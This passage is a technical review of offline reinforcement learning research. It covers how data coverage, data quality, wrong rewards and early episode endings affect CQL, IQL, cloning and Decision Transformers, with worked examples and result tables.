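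The advantage on long tasks is less certain. *When should we prefer Decision Transformers for Offline Reinforcement Learning?* compares CQL with cloning and the Decision Transformer, a network that predicts the next action from the recent history and a desired return. On D4RL and a set of robot manipulation tasks, the paper reports that cloning and the Decision Transformer become preferable to CQL as tasks get longer and when the demonstrations come from people. This can be consistent with the earlier finding, because a long task gives a cloned policy more chances to fail but also makes values harder to learn, as in the combination-lock experiments.

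### Behaviour in new states

The arithmetic about recoveries concerns states missing from an expert's data. Park and colleagues measured how much such states matter in their 2024 study of value learning. They trained policies offline with IQL on six D4RL tasks, then trained them further online. As training went on, they compared each policy's actions with an expert policy's in three sets of states: the training data, held-out data from the same source, and the states the policy itself visited.

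In many of the tasks, the error in the policy's own states fell as the scores improved, while the errors on the training and held-out data stayed flat. The error in the policy's own states was also the best predictor of the score. These measurements are the basis for the paper's conclusion that scores often depend on how a policy handles new states.

Constraining actions does little to help when the policy reaches states missing from the data. Suppose the data for a self-driving car come from an expert who never strays more than 10 centimetres from the middle of the lane. If the learned policy drifts half a metre to one side, BCQ's generative model has to generate actions for a position that is not in the data. It will probably generate driving straight on, as the expert did in the nearest recorded positions. A log from a less steady driver would include that position and the steering that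 corrects it.

To test whether such data are worth the loss in quality, Park and colleagues collected datasets by adding different amounts of noise to the actions of expert policies. They trained IQL on a large maze for a four-legged robot and on a task in which a robotic hand turns a pen. Performance generally improved with noisier data, even though the recorded actions were worse. They advise practitioners to prioritize high coverage over high returns, particularly around the states an optimal policy is likely to visit. The focus on those states fits the results of Santos and colleagues, who found that coverage far from the optimal policy helped little.

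The best way to use the learned values also depended on the data. With values from IQL, best-of-N sampling from a cloned policy scored 24 on the large maze, and a policy trained to maximize the value estimates while staying near the data scored 17. On exploratory data from a two-legged walker, best-of-N sampling scored 140 and the other policy scored 191. Choosing only among likely recorded actions severely limits performance when most recorded actions are poor for the task.

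If collecting new data is impossible, the agent can adjust its actions during use. Park and colleagues replaced the policy's action a with

a + β ∇_a Q(s, a)

where the gradient points towards actions with higher estimated values and β sets the size of the step. If the estimate rises by 2 per unit of action and β is 0.05, the action shifts by 0.1. This one-line change improved IQL on many of eight tasks, often by a wide margin. Some of the gain may come from IQL's weak way of turning values into a policy rather than from better behaviour in new states. The change also moves the agent away from the recorded actions, so it depends on the value estimates being reliable there.

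### Good policies from wrong rewards

Offline algorithms can learn good policies from some datasets even when the rewards are wrong, so a high benchmark score is weaker evidence of learning from the rewards than is normally assumed. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) replaced the rewards in standard datasets with zeros, random numbers, or the true rewards multiplied by −1. On several datasets, the learned policies still did much better than the behaviour policy and its clone. On data from the one-legged hopping robot, some even outperformed policies trained with the true rewards.

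Li and colleagues attribute this to pessimism in the algorithm combined with bias in the data. A sufficiently pessimistic learner behaves as though it had to maximise the given reward without ever leaving the states and actions the data covers. Whether the resulting policy is good then depends on what an agent must do to stay within them.

The hopping robot's episodes end when it falls. For the tests with wrong rewards, the researchers removed the transitions that ended episodes, so a fall took the agent out of the data. Suppose pessimism costs one point for every step outside the data, and γ = 0.99. The three wrong rewards then give these returns:

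| Reward used in training | Staying within the data | Leaving the data for good |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | −100 |
| Random, with an average of 0.5 | 50 | −50 |
| Negated, −1 per step | −100 | −200 |

Staying upright is the better choice in every row. In the dataset from a mediocre hopping policy, an episode's score was almost proportional to its length, so an agent that learned to stay upright along recorded paths also scored well. If a fall had instead ended the run with a value of zero, an agent with negated rewards would have fallen at once, because doing so would have lost it only one point.

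Expert data produce the effect in another way. If every recorded action is an expert's, the agent can stay within the data only by acting like the expert, regardless of the rewards.

The effect disappeared when there were many ways to stay within the data. The running cheetah's episodes all last 1,000 steps, so their length doesn't indicate their quality. On its non-expert datasets, policies trained with wrong rewards usually did no better than cloning. On its mixture of mediocre and expert data, scores fell as the rewards became more misleading. Learning from the hopping robot's and the walker's replay data also required good rewards, because the behaviour in it was varied. Diverse data can therefore be a disadvantage when the rewards are unreliable.

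The effect also depended on the algorithm. It was strongest in ATAC and PSPI, two provably pessimistic methods. IQL was less robust, and CQL was less robust still. The experiments did not include BCQ, which may have a weaker tendency to stay within the data over a whole episode because its constraint applies to one action at a time.

For anyone reading benchmark tables, this means that a good score on the hopping robot may reflect caution more than skill at maximising rewards. Li and colleagues recommend also training each algorithm with wrong rewards, and they turn the results into an estimate of how much the dataset helps:

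estimated bias = J* / (J* − J_worst)

where J* is the best possible return and J_worst is the lowest true return obtained with any of the three wrong rewards. If J* is 100 and J_worst is 80, the estimate is 5. If J_worst is 20, it is 1.25. The estimate becomes infinite when a policy trained on wrong rewards matches the best possible return, which happened with ATAC on expert data from the hopping robot and the walker.

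They found a similar bias in 15 robot manipulation tasks, where recording stopped after a success or after 500 steps. Policies trained by ATAC and PSPI with wrong rewards generally succeeded at least as often as cloned policies. In many tasks, cloning also outperformed offline learning with the true rewards. Most of the data were noisy demonstrations, on which Kumar and colleagues' findings suggest that learning from rewards should do better than cloning. Noise in the data therefore does not guarantee that it will.

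### Random schedules and colliding robots

Two recent studies came to opposite conclusions about poor data. In *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality*, an offline learner did best when trained on random schedules. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalisation with Sequence Models in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Hidaoui, Ebead and colleagues, 2026), teams of agents did worst when trained on low-return data.

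The scheduling task is to assign the steps of many jobs to machines so that the last job finishes as early as possible. The researchers generated training data for 500 problems with simple dispatching rules, with a genetic algorithm and with random choices. They scored each method by its gap, the percentage by which its schedules exceeded the best known finishing times. These are the results when the trained policy produced one schedule per problem:

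| Training data | Schedules per problem | TQ | SACo | Gap for the offline learner | Gap for cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dispatching rules | 16 | 0.58 | 1.0 | 12.3% | 29.1% |
| Genetic algorithm | 200 | 0.89 | 3.0 | 13.1% | 13.9% |
| Both | 216 | 0.81 | 4.0 | 11.3% | 22.4% |
| Random | 100 | 0.58 | 7.7 | 10.7% | 21.9% |

Across these and some other datasets, the rank correlation between coverage and the learner's gap was −0.95, so broader coverage was associated with better schedules. Trajectory quality had no significant correlation with the gap. As in the 2021 study, cloning did best on the highest-quality data. IQL did worst on the random data, perhaps because it never evaluates unseen actions in its targets, so it has less need for data about them.

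The comparison is flawed because SACo is meant for datasets of equal size, and the random dataset has about six times as many schedules per problem as the dispatching-rule dataset. This difference in size accounts for much of the random dataset's higher coverage. It cannot account for all of it, because the genetic algorithm produced twice as many schedules as the random policy but covered less than half as many state-action pairs.

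The researchers argued that scheduling suits random data because the penalty for each delay is immediate and because every schedule has the same number of steps, however bad it is. They then removed these advantages one at a time, on smaller problems:

| Training data | Standard | Episodes may end early | Cruder reward | Reward only at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dispatching rules | 11.9% | 27.4% | 19.8% | 13.7% |
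| Genetic algorithm | 11.9% | 38.0% | 17.6% | 12.9% |
| Random | 11.6% | 39.1% | 20.5% | 13.7% |

Ending episodes early lowered results by far the most. With a 10% chance of ending at each step and about 50 steps per schedule, only about one episode in 200 would reach the end. The random data lost their small lead in all three tests. Moving the reward to the end of the episode lowered results slightly more for the random data than for the other datasets in this table, but when the policy could generate 100 schedules and keep the best, results fell more for the data from dispatching rules.

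Hidaoui and colleagues recorded an online agent's training on a simulated warehouse task for teams of robots. They divided the data into low-quality trajectories, from the first two thirds of training, and high-quality ones, from the last third. They then trained three algorithms on each part: one based on behavior cloning, one based on CQL, and Oryx, which keeps its policy close to the data. All three did worst with the low-quality data, both in the warehouses in the training data and in new ones. The high-quality data improved performance in the familiar warehouses, but only marginally in new ones.

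The warehouse lacks both features that made random schedules useful. The robots earn a reward only when they deliver a requested item, and a collision ends the episode. If clumsy robots have a 5% chance of colliding at each step, only 8% of their episodes last 50 steps. Most of their data would then come from the beginning of the task and contain no reward, whereas a random schedule always reaches the end and receives a score. Early endings are probably the more important difference, because the scheduling results changed little when the reward came only at the end.

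This explanation is an inference, because neither study included the other's task. The warehouse robots must also coordinate while each sees only its immediate surroundings, which could itself make clumsy data harder to use. A direct test would be a version of the warehouse in which collisions did not end the episode.

Hidaoui and colleagues' other experiments suggest that variety matters even where low-quality data do not help. More transitions from a fixed set of warehouses improved performance in those warehouses but not in new ones. Training on more kinds of warehouse improved performance in new ones, and the best result, averaged over the three algorithms, was about 5.4 times the result from training on a single kind. After training on all the available kinds, the CQL-based version reached 62% of the online agent's score in new warehouses, and cloning reached 42%.

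In a food-gathering task whose data came mostly from expert play, the order reversed, and CQL scored 56% to cloning's 80%. The researchers suspect that CQL performs poorly when the data are too narrow. Schweighofer and colleagues had found that constrained methods, including CQL, did well on high-quality data with low coverage, but they tested each policy on the same task that produced its data.
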